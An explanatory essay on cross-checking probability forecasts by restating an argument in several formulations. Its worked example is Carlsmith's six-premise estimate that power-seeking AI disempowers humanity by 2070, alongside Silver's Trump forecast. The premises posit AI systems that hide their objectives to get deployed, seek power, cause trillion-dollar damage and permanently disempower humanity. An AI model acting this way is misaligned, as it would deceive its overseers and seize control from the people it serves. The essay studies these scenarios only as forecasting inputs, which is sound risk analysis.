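# Cross-checking a probability forecast by restating its argument in several formulations

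## Background: premises, conditional probabilities and the example used throughout

Forecasters sometimes estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps. They write an argument whose premises, if all true, lead to the catastrophe, judge how likely each premise is, and multiply the probabilities. They can check the result by restating the argument with fewer or more steps, or with the steps worded as ways of staying safe, then judging the new premises and calculating again. Both calculations concern the same event, so they should agree. If one gives 1% and the other 15%, at least one of the judgements behind them is mistaken. Forecasters can discover this without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens.

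A *formulation* is one way of breaking an argument into premises and wording them. A *premise probability* is the probability a forecaster gives a premise, assuming all earlier premises in the list are true. The *implied probability* is the overall probability calculated from the premise probabilities. A *direct estimate* is an overall probability that the forecaster judges in one step.

### Probabilities without frequencies

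The numbers in such an argument are subjective probabilities, or credences, which express how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 should think that a bet risking £7 on rain to win £3 favours neither side.

Weather forecasters can check credences of this sort against a record. They look at all the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on about 70% of those days, the forecasts at that level were well calibrated.

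A catastrophe that has never happened has no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. A forecaster can look at related cases, such as earlier dangerous technologies, but deciding which cases are similar enough is itself a judgement that needs checking. Even the eventual outcome may be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the probability of a catastrophe by some date at 5%, another puts it at 40%, and the date passes safely. The first gave the safe outcome 95% and the second gave it 60%, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only about 1.6. Without waiting for the outcome, anyone can check whether a forecaster's judgements fit together.

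### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B given A), is the probability that B is true on the assumption that A is. Formally it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that definition, and applying it twice, gives the chain rule for three claims:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A traveller has to change trains late in the evening. She gets stranded if her first train runs late (A), the connecting train leaves without her (B), and the railway cancels the last train of the night (C). She puts A at 20%, B given A at 50%, and C given both at 25%. The product is 2.5%. Out of 1,000 such journeys, the first train runs late on 200, she misses the connection on 100 of those, and the railway cancels the last train on 25 of those 100.

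People tend to get numbers like the 25% wrong. On an ordinary evening the railway might cancel the last train only 5% of the time. But an evening when the first train ran late is more likely than usual to have storms or staff shortages, which also cause cancellations. If the traveller had multiplied by the ordinary 5%, she would have got 0.5%, which is five times too low. The probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps aren't independent, as long as each one is conditional on everything earlier in the list. Estimating each one means imagining that the earlier steps have already happened and asking what else would be different.

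### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if they can all be correct at once under the rules of probability. Suppose the traveller also makes a direct, intuitive estimate that she has a 10% risk of getting stranded in exactly this way. Her four numbers are now incoherent, because 20%, 50% and 25% multiply to 2.5%, not 10%.

At least one of the four must be wrong, whatever the trains do, because correct probabilities obey the rules and these four together don't. This holds whether one takes the correct probabilities to be long-run frequencies or the credences that the evidence best supports. Breaking the rules can also lose a bettor money. A person who gives rain 70% and no rain 40% should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 40p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. She has then spent £1.10 on a pair of tickets that will pay exactly £1.

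Incoherence shows that there is an error but not where it is. The traveller may have overestimated her overall risk, or she may have forgotten how common cancellations are on stormy nights.

Checking for coherence can expose an error in a forecast but can't show that the forecast is right. A forecaster who gives six premises 95% each gets an implied probability of 74%, and one who gives the same six premises 10% each gets one in a million. Both sets are coherent, but they can't both be right. Someone consistently biased towards alarm or comfort could restate an argument many times and get the same wrong answer each time.

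### Odds and log odds

When probabilities are small, percentage points are a poor measure of whether the gap between two answers matters. For example, 0.2% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is five times the first, one chance in 100 rather than one in 500.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p). At 0.2% the odds are 1 to 499, and at 1% they are 1 to 99, a ratio of about five. To move from 0.2% to 1%, a reasonable person would need evidence about five times as likely to appear when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. Evidence of the same strength would move someone from 50% to 83%.

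*Log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, equal ratios of odds become equal distances. With natural logarithms, 0.2% is −6.21 and 1% is −4.60, a distance of 1.6, which is also the distance from 50% to 83%. The distance from 50% to 50.8% is only 0.03, although that change is also 0.8 percentage points, like the change from 0.2% to 1%.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

One of the best-documented arguments of this kind is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates how likely it is that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date so that many readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but he described the report's views as personal, rough and unstable when he announced the draft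 (*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*).

The argument is about systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, pursuing objectives using a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, which means their models represent with reasonable accuracy how gaining or losing power would affect the pursuit of their objectives. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

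Carlsmith calls behaviour *misaligned* when it is unintended and arises from problems with a system's objectives rather than from incompetence. In a March 2022 talk, he compared an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, with one who cleverly steals the company's money, which is misalignment. The worry about power is that a capable system with the wrong objectives has a reason to seek money, resources and continued operation, because these help with almost any objective. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

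The table lists the premises in plain words, with the probabilities he gave them in April 2021. The last column shows the product of the premise probabilities down to that row.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Premise probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
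| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, between them, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
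| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The implied probability is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

He acknowledges that he supports some of the numbers in more depth than others. The 65% on the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise 80%, leaving 20% for the possibility that people get the useful work done with collections of specialised systems that don't plan or model the world in the relevant sense. On the third, he expects a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, under any conditions, to be much harder to build than a useful one that falls short of that. But the premise compares the difficulty of making a system that is safe in the conditions it will really meet with the difficulty of making an unsafe one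 that still looks good enough to release, and he found this comparison much harder to think about. An unsafe system might get released by hiding its objectives, but he regards that as a fairly specific behaviour and expects ordinary testing to expose many other problems first.

Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise is conditional on the earlier ones. It is his probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of unintended damage if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones. He writes that conditioning on the second and third premises raises this probability a lot. His probability for the fifth premise also assumes that this damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, has already happened. He thinks things look dire by that point, but he still puts the chance that the failures spread to all of humanity below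 50%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the same six premises but drops the conditions and treats each premise as a separate claim. That suits his purpose of attacking the reasoning rather than calculating a probability. Assigning probabilities to his versions and multiplying them would repeat the traveller's mistake with the last train. His criticism also gives a reason to expect the probabilities of the premises to rise and fall together. The leading arguments for the third and fourth premises both rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue power as a means, so a reader who comes to doubt that thesis should lower both probabilities.

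### What the 5% covers and how firm it was

The 5.1% is the probability that all six premises are true, but a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if one of them were false. For instance, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seize power. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5.1% as a lower bound and says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios. He does not count cases in which AI does harm by empowering the wrong people. Two estimates of "AI risk" can therefore disagree without any incoherence if they cover different scenarios.

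He also warns that he hadn't worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and that the numbers should be "held very lightly". The possible biases he lists include the difficulty of imagining that the earlier premises are true, and a tendency for long lists of premises to lower the final probability, which is the complaint behind the so-called multiple-stage fallacy. Partly for that reason, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in reversed wording.

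When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end estimates into all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Fairly small differences in each premise can produce a range this wide. If six premises have equal probabilities, their product is 1% when each is 46%, 5% when each is 61%, and 40% when each is 86%. A spread of that size in any one premise would look like ordinary disagreement between informed people. Carlsmith also tried sampling each premise's probability from a range, which narrowed the result somewhat, but he notes that this misses certain correlations. If people who are too optimistic about one premise are usually too optimistic about the others, their errors add up instead of cancelling.

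Carlsmith's central estimate also varied, from about 1% to 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In odds, 10% is eleven times 1%, so any disagreement between two of his formulations has to be compared with this ordinary variation. In the March 2022 talk, he gave a higher upper end, saying that he could get up to 40% or higher in some moods, and quite low in others.

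In the same talk he put his overall probability above 10%, having raised his numbers mainly on the second to fifth premises. A May 2022 note in the report gives the same figure. He didn't publish a new set of six probabilities, but small changes could have been enough. Raising those four premises to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, and leaving the first and last unchanged, doubles the product to 10.4%.

Later figures are harder to compare with the original. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced an abridgement for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. The conclusion he quoted from it gives a "greater than 10%" risk that humans will permanently lose power to AI, but within his lifetime rather than by 2070. The premises hardly changed, and Thorstad takes the same six, still dated 2070, from the 2025 book version.

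The most recent figure is from November 2025, when Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gave no time frame or list of premises. The figure may reflect more worry about the six-premise scenario, a longer period, or routes to catastrophe that the six premises exclude, so it can't be used to check the 5%.

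## How to restate an argument so that the answers can be compared

Two probabilities can contradict each other only if they concern the same event, or events with a known logical relation. A 5% chance of rain in Oslo doesn't conflict with a 40% chance of rain in Bergen. A forecaster restating an argument therefore takes the most care over the wording, before assigning new probabilities.

### The procedure

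The forecaster starts by defining the outcome and the date precisely. "Catastrophe from AI this century" is too loose, because she might picture a takeover by AI while answering one version and a war fought with AI while answering the next. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models as forecasters of world events, using questions that each have a title, a text defining what counts as a yes, and a resolution date. Carlsmith is this careful in places, for instance in specifying that the trillion dollars of damage are 2021 dollars. But his negative versions begin "By 2070" and his positive ones "Before 2070", so a literal reader could ask whether a catastrophe during 2070 counts. A one-year ambiguity hardly matters in a forecast over five decades, but it could account for the whole mismatch between answers in a forecast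 for next year.

She then writes the second formulation and notes how it relates to the first. The two may describe the same event, one may be the negation of the other, or one may be a special case of the other. This relation is easy to get wrong. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write their restated questions, then ran a separate check to discard any that lacked the intended relation, such as a supposed negation whose criteria weren't the opposite of the original's. It's best to settle the relation before seeing any results, because someone looking at two inconsistent probabilities will be tempted to decide that the events weren't quite the same.

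Next she judges the new premises without relying on her earlier answers, which is the hard part. If she derives the new probabilities from the old ones, they will agree, and she will have tested only her arithmetic. Researchers who test language models can avoid this by putting each question in a separate conversation, so that the model doesn't see its other answers. A human forecaster can't forget her answers at will, but she can leave a few weeks between the two formulations. She can also ask a colleague who hasn't seen the first set of numbers, but then the gap between the answers reflects their difference of opinion as well as the change in wording.

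Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers into the six-premise argument without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had underestimated the fourth premise and raised his estimate to about 4%. The procedure needs fresh judgements like this one, but Shah used the same formulation as Carlsmith, so we can't tell from his result whether a different wording would have changed either estimate.

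The last step is to calculate both implied probabilities and compare them without rounding. The comparison should be in log odds if the probabilities are small, and it should allow for noise, because even a forecaster with compatible opinions won't give identical numbers on two occasions. Paleka and colleagues point out that nobody should discard an election model for giving a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on another. They count a mismatch as a failure only if it is at least as bad as giving two parties a combined 110% chance of winning the same election.

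Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated noise from real conflict in language models' probability judgements. He gave the models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of some event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. The direct answer should equal the average of the event's probabilities given each cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. He also put some of the questions in three near-identical wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that...", "Estimate the probability that..."). If the gap between the direct answer and the weighted average varies around zero as the wording changes, the model's answers are noisy, but if a similar gap appears in all three wordings, its judgements conflict.

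Two of the models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap between formulations, 0.26 in log odds, and nearly the same noise. After correcting for the noise, Potash estimated a persistent gap of 0.11 for GLM, with a confidence interval reaching down to zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's gap but not Gemini's. A human forecaster can measure her own noise by answering the original formulation twice, some weeks apart. If those two answers differ by 0.5 in log odds, a gap of 0.5 between formulations is no evidence of a conflict.

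### Lower bounds, upper bounds and exact answers

Two formulations of an argument don't always have to give the same probability. How the two probabilities must relate depends on whether the premises are sufficient for the outcome, necessary for it, or both.

Premises are *jointly sufficient* if the outcome happens whenever all of them are true. It might also happen in other ways, so its probability is at least the implied probability. A premise is *necessary* if the outcome can't happen without it. If every premise in a list is necessary, then all of them are true whenever the outcome happens, so its probability is at most the implied probability:

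- Jointly sufficient premises: P(outcome) ≥ P(all premises true)
- Premises that are each necessary: P(outcome) ≤ P(all premises true)

Only a list that is both sufficient and necessary gives the probability of the outcome exactly.

Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, but not all of them are necessary, so he calls estimates based on them lower bounds. He also notes that misaligned systems might be deployed by accident, even if nobody finds them attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for these exceptions, which brings his estimate for any such catastrophe to between 6% and 7%. This estimate would be incoherent if it were lower than his 5.1% for the six premises together, for example 4%.

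To get an upper bound for the same outcome, a forecaster needs premises that every such catastrophe must satisfy. Two such premises might be that AI systems capable of overpowering humanity exist by 2070, and that misaligned systems do over a trillion dollars of damage by then. It is hard to see how all of humanity could permanently lose power without both. A forecaster who gives the first premise 70%, and the second 20% given the first, has an upper bound of 14%. If she also accepts Carlsmith's numbers, her probability for the outcome should lie between 5.1% and 14%. If her upper bound had been 3%, she would know, without estimating the outcome directly, that her judgements conflict.

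Two lower bounds never conflict. If one list of sufficient premises implies 5% and another implies 1%, the outcome has a probability of at least 5%, and the 1% list describes a less likely way for it to happen. The two figures have to agree only if the lists describe the same scenario.

A lower bound becomes an upper bound when subtracted from 100%. If the probability of catastrophe is at least 5.1%, the probability of avoiding it is at most 94.9%. Anyone who reads 94.9% as the exact chance of avoiding every catastrophe of this type is assuming that there are no other routes to such a catastrophe.

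### Five kinds of restatement

Paleka and colleagues list ten relations that a forecaster's answers must satisfy, and most restatements of an argument rely on a few of them. The table gives the simplest form of the relation for each kind of restatement.

| Restatement | What must hold | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Merging premises | P(B and C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) | The separate numbers are all too low or too high, or the merged premise hides how much has to happen |
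| Splitting a premise | The same equality, with the product on the new side | The forecaster overlooked a step inside the original premise |
| Reversing the wording | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | The wording affected the judgement |
| Reordering the conditions | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B) | The forecaster misjudged how far A and B go together |
| Listing separate routes | P(R or S) = P(R) + P(S) − P(R and S) | The general estimate leaves out a route, or the list counts some cases twice |

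When premises are merged, the new premise must be true exactly when all the premises it replaces are true. Carlsmith gives his last three premises probabilities of 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to 24.7%. Anyone who accepts those numbers should give about 25% to the merged premise that deployed systems disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe, assuming the first three premises. Someone who would instead give it 60% should reconsider the three separate numbers, the 60%, or both.

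Dropping a premise, unlike merging it, broadens the scenario, so its probability can only rise or stay the same. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election candidate, who can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%.

**Splitting.** Neither part of a split premise can be less probable than the whole. Carlsmith gives 65% to his fourth premise, on the trillion dollars of damage. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects a good number of smaller failures to serve as warning shots, so damage on this scale would require an inadequate response to them. A forecaster might therefore split the premise into "companies keep deploying such systems despite earlier failures" and "those systems do over a trillion dollars of damage". If she gives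 the first part only 50%, she can't keep 65% for the whole.

This split, however, assumes that there will be earlier failures. A huge first accident without any warning would satisfy Carlsmith's premise but not the split version, so the new product is only a lower bound. This is a common mistake in splitting a premise. An extra step makes the story more vivid but also excludes some of the ways the premise could come true. Replacing the first part with "companies deploy such systems, whether or not there have been earlier failures" would fix it.

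**Reversing.** The probability that a premise is true and the probability that it is false must add up to 100%. If a catastrophe scenario requires every premise on a list to be true, one false premise is enough to avoid it. The probability of avoiding the scenario is therefore the chance that the first premise is false, plus the chance that the first is true but the second is false, and so on through the list. It is not the product of the probabilities that each premise is false. Reversing the premises can reveal an inconsistency only if the forecaster makes new estimates instead of subtracting the old ones from 100%.

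**Reordering.** The traveller from the background section thought her first train would run late and make her miss the connection on 10% of evenings, and that the railway would cancel the last train on 25% of those. That gave her a 2.5% risk of getting stranded. She then estimates the same risk starting with the cancellation. She thinks the railway cancels the last train on 7% of all evenings, and that on 15% of those a late first train also makes her miss the connection. This gives about 1%. To match the 2.5%, the 15% would have to be 36%. She allowed for the storms and staff shortages that cause both problems when she estimated the 25%, but hardly adjusted for them when she estimated the 15%, which is close to the 10% for an average evening.

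Reordering is a good way to find such errors, but it can produce questions that nobody knows how to think about. Paleka and colleagues had to filter out combinations of unrelated events, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. Even when the events are connected, the forecaster may have to reason backwards from an outcome she can barely picture, as in "How likely was it that companies had strong incentives to build these systems, given that the systems have disempowered humanity?"

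**Listing routes.** Instead of one chain, a forecaster can list several routes to the same outcome and estimate the probability of each. The probability that at least one of them happens can't be lower than that of the most probable route or higher than the sum of all of them. If the routes overlap, it is simplest to define each one as "this route and none of the earlier ones" and then add the probabilities. A direct estimate of the outcome contradicts the route estimates if it is lower than the largest of them, but if it is higher than their sum, the list may only be incomplete.

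Some of these checks are easier to pass than others, and the easiest is whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. Potash found that nearly all of his models' answers passed simple checks like this one, and that failures appeared when the models had to reason through a hidden cause. When Yuan and colleagues asked a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1 related questions separately, its average squared error was 0.047 for an event and its negation, and 0.224 for longer lists of cases of which exactly one had to occur. Part of the difference arises because the longer sums include more answers.

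### The positive versions in Carlsmith's appendix

Carlsmith's appendix restates the six-premise argument in three ways, with probabilities but no commentary. One version keeps the original's negative wording but cuts the premises from six to three, to guard against the biases he feared from a long list. The other two, one short and one with all six premises, use positive wording (in his words, "we'll be fine" rather than "we're doomed") to counteract other framing effects.

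The longer positive version lists six ways the world could avoid the scenario, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Each probability is conditional on none of the earlier ways having happened. The table follows 100% of possible futures through the list.

| | Exit | Probability if reached | Futures that reach it | Futures that leave here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It isn't possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 35% | 100% | 35.0% |
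| 2 | There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 65% | 13.0% |
| 3 | Safe systems aren't much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 60% | 52% | 31.2% |
| 4 | No power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage | 35% | 20.8% | 7.3% |
| 5 | The power-seeking doesn't grow until it disempowers humanity | 60% | 13.5% | 8.1% |
| 6 | The disempowerment isn't an existential catastrophe | 5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

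The last column adds up to 94.9%, which Carlsmith rounds to 95%. This total includes the 0.3% of futures in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity but the result isn't an existential catastrophe, so "we'll be fine" is too optimistic a description of it.

The 94.9% and the original 5.1% must add up to 100%, because each exit's probability is 100% minus that of the matching negative premise. The first exit has a probability of 35% because the first negative premise had 65%, and the second has 20% because the second negative premise had 80%. The conditions match too. "Not 1" in the positive list means that it does become possible and feasible to build APS systems, and the second premise of the original is conditional on the same thing. Subtracting every premise probability from 100% and following the exits always gives one minus the original product, so the two versions would have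 agreed just as well if Carlsmith had given all six premises 99%, or 1%.

The shorter positive version, with probabilities of 35%, 65% and 80%, is related in the same way to the shorter negative version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The positive version's exits account for 35%, 42.25% and 18.2% of futures, which add up to 95.45%. The negative version's probabilities multiply to the remaining 4.55%.

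Writing the premises in positive form could still change a forecast. Someone who reads "there won't be strong incentives to build APS systems: 20%" may feel that 20% is too low and reduce the 80%. But only the final numbers appear in the appendix, and Carlsmith says that he tried to make his probabilities "consistent across the board". A reader therefore can't tell from the agreement between the positive and negative versions whether the wording affected his judgement. To test that, someone would have to answer the positive questions without knowing the answers to the negative ones. Positive wording can also mean listing the things that all have to go right, instead of negating each step towards disaster. The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that the argument for survival should itself take this form.

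### The shorter negative version

The restatement with three negative premises contains judgements that don't follow from the original six:

| | Premise (by 2070) | Premise probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2 | Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% |
| 3 | Deployed systems that seek power in unintended ways disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe | 20% |

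Carlsmith leaves the probability of the first premise unchanged. The third premise roughly merges the last three of the original, and he drops the premise about strong incentives. Without it, the premise about the difficulty of alignment covers more situations than before, and he lowers its probability from 40% to 35%. He explains in a footnote that, where there are no strong incentives to build APS systems, he expects an unsafe system to be less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

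The new 35% can be compared with the old numbers. Assume that APS systems are feasible. By Carlsmith's original estimates there is an 80% chance of strong incentives, in which case alignment is difficult in the relevant sense with 40% probability. Let *x* be the probability that it is difficult if strong incentives are absent, which the original argument never asks about. Then the overall probability of difficulty has to be

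0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x* = 0.32 + 0.20*x*

Setting this equal to 0.35 gives *x* = 0.15. The two formulations are therefore consistent if alignment difficulty has a 15% probability without strong incentives and a 40% probability with them. The direction of this difference agrees with his explanation, and a reader can now judge whether its size is plausible. Someone who thinks that companies would be almost as careless with a mildly useful system as with a very useful one should put *x* close to 40%.

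The equation also shows which answers would have failed the check. Since *x* must be between 0 and 1, the new premise's probability had to be between 32% and 52%. If Carlsmith had given it 25%, his answers would have been inconsistent whatever he believed about worlds without strong incentives. His explanation, that difficulty is less likely without such incentives, narrows the range to between 32% and 40%. His 35% falls within that range, which is unsurprising because he had the first set of numbers in mind when he chose it.

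Reordering the conditions lets us also ask how likely strong incentives are if alignment turns out to be difficult in this sense. Strong incentives and alignment difficulty occur together in 32% of the futures in which APS systems are feasible, and difficulty occurs in 35%, so the answer must be 91%. Carlsmith doesn't give a number for this. A forecaster who wanted to test his figures could estimate it before doing the division, and use that estimate as an independent check on the 15%.

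### A mismatch that rounding hides

Carlsmith gives an implied probability of about 5% for both the six-premise version and the shorter negative one. To two decimal places, the probabilities are 5.14% and 4.55%. He doesn't comment on the difference. The comparison below is not in his report but uses only his published numbers.

The narrower scenario has the higher estimate, but it cannot be more probable than the broader one. In any future where all six original premises are true, APS systems are feasible, safe ones are much harder to build, and deployed systems have disempowered humanity and caused an existential catastrophe, so all three short premises are true as well. The short version also covers futures without strong incentives, which the six premises exclude. The short version's probability therefore has to be at least 5.14%.

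The first two short premises multiply to 22.75%. For the product to reach 5.14%, the third would have to be at least 22.6%, but Carlsmith gave it 20%. The original premises lead to the same 22.6%. If alignment is difficult, there is a 91% chance that strong incentives are present too, and in that case the last three original premises give a 24.7% chance of catastrophe, which multiplies out to 22.6%. The other 9% of cases, without strong incentives, can only raise this figure. If they were as dangerous as the rest, the third premise would be 24.7% and the short version would imply 5.6%.

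That would also fit well with the percentage point or two that Carlsmith wanted to add for scenarios outside the six premises. Catastrophes without strong incentives would account for about half a point, and the rest would cover accidental deployment, systems that don't count as APS systems, and anything else he had in mind.

The mismatch could come from the 20% or from a number in the six-premise version. Lowering the original fifth premise from 40% to 35% would also remove it, by bringing the six-premise version down to 4.5%. All of Carlsmith's numbers are multiples of five, and the third short premise needed a value between 20% and 25%, so he may just have rounded it the wrong way.

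The two answers differ by 0.13 in log odds. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, a range of 2.4 in log odds, which is almost twenty times as large. His low-end and high-end estimates are even further apart, at about 0.1% (which can appear as 1% in text copied from the PDF) and about 40%.

Paleka and colleagues offer another yardstick. They score a mismatch by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster's numbers. Rewritten for two answers *p* and *q* that ought to be equal, their formula for checking a question against its negation is

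score = −2 log(√(*pq*) + √((1−*p*)(1−*q*)))

Answers of 50% and 40% score about 0.01, the threshold for failure. Carlsmith's answers of 5.14% and 4.55% score about 0.0002, a fiftieth of that. His answers are incoherent, but the discrepancy is too small to suggest that either version of the argument is far off.

He doubted that the exercise did "all that much" to remove biases and framing effects, especially since he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises, though he added that perhaps it was a start. In a footnote he called the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful", but he didn't describe anything that changed as a result. He also thought it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, to show necessary steps that the current wording hides, and left that for others to try. The published appendix has only two numbers that he couldn't have obtained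 by copying or subtracting: the 35% for alignment difficulty without the premise about incentives, and the 20% for everything that comes after it.

### Premises without conditions

Thorstad's restatement drops the conditions from the six premises. This changes what every number would mean, even though it looks like the smallest change of all.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking by AI grows until humanity is permanently disempowered. He gave it 40%, assuming that misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. If asked about it without any assumptions, someone with his views should give a number not much above 5%, because he thinks damage on that scale is unlikely.

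The arithmetic is simpler if we assume that no premise can be true unless all the earlier ones are. This isn't quite right, since there could be strong incentives to build something that nobody knows how to build, but it is close for the later premises. The unconditional probabilities are then the running products from Carlsmith's table: 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The last is already the answer. Multiplying all six gives 0.0026%, which is almost 2,000 times too low, because it counts the doubt about whether APS systems are feasible six times, the doubt about incentives five times, and so on.

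Unconditional probabilities still set limits on the answer. The probability that all n premises are true can't be higher than that of the least probable premise. It also can't be lower than the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Six premises with unconditional probabilities of 95% could all be true with any probability from 70% to 95%, depending on how they are correlated, whereas six conditional probabilities of 95% give a single answer, 73.5%. A reader who mistook Carlsmith's original six numbers for unconditional probabilities could conclude only that the answer lies between 0% and 40%.

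The upper limit is useful to a critic who objects to one premise. A reader who accepts Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence might give the premise about power-seeking an unconditional probability of 2%. That reader can conclude that the six-premise scenario has at most a 2% chance, without forming a view on the other five premises.

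## How the number of premises moves the result

Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions both implied a probability of about 5%. According to a well-known criticism of this kind of forecast, though, people tend to get lower probabilities when they split an argument into more premises, whatever the argument is about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

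Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out Yudkowsky's objection that a long enough list of stages can produce a low probability for almost any claim, including true ones. He traces the low answers to three errors. People don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, so they judge a late stage much as they would have at the start. They also avoid assigning high probabilities, and multiplying many moderate ones gives a tiny product. Finally, they ignore ways the outcome could happen without one of the stages. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a reason to keep adding stages. Yudkowsky concludes that people should give up the method altogether.

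The chain rule itself isn't in dispute. The question is whether people can come up with the conditional probabilities that it needs.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He named six stages Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of surviving each, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

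By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%, which is nine times the odds. Arbital suggests that the markets' figure corresponds to roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. It accepts that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. Silver's mistake was more likely his assumption that Trump would still have no more than an even chance at each later stage after winning the early contests.

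This comparison is a little unfair to Silver. In August, he had to allow for every way Trump might pass the first four stages, including narrowly, while traders in March knew how Trump had passed them. So the right August probabilities for the last two stages were probably above 50%, but not necessarily as high as 80% and 90%.

The last stage is also an example of ignoring other routes. Party leaders might have tried to stop Trump at a contested convention, but he won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight. A forecaster who thought a fight was 50% likely and gave Trump a 50% chance of winning it should have given him a 75% chance of getting through this stage.

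Silver explained the forecast differently. In May 2016 he admitted to "a big mistake", and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports that he blamed most of it on relying on educated guesses without a statistical model. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, adds that Silver did not build one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and has left too little data. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's claim that he thought he should have started from a probability of 10–12%. He would have got 12% by giving each of six stages a probability of 70%.

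By early January 2016, according to Morris, Silver was giving Trump a 12% or 13% chance. Even if we count the first two stages as passed by then, four more at 50% each would have left only 6%. So before any state had voted, Silver's forecast was already about double what his own stages implied.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, propose a check that Silver could have made in August. Each of the 17 candidates had to attract attention, survive scrutiny and accumulate delegates. If the same reasoning gave each of them 1.6%, the total would be 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. Six even chances therefore can't describe a typical candidate, but Silver's forecast for Trump could still have been coherent, because he thought Trump was unusually weak and could have given the others more. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam reply that Trump was leading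 in the polls, so his rivals faced greater obstacles, but that is an argument about Trump's strength rather than about coherence.

### How much a passed stage should change the next one

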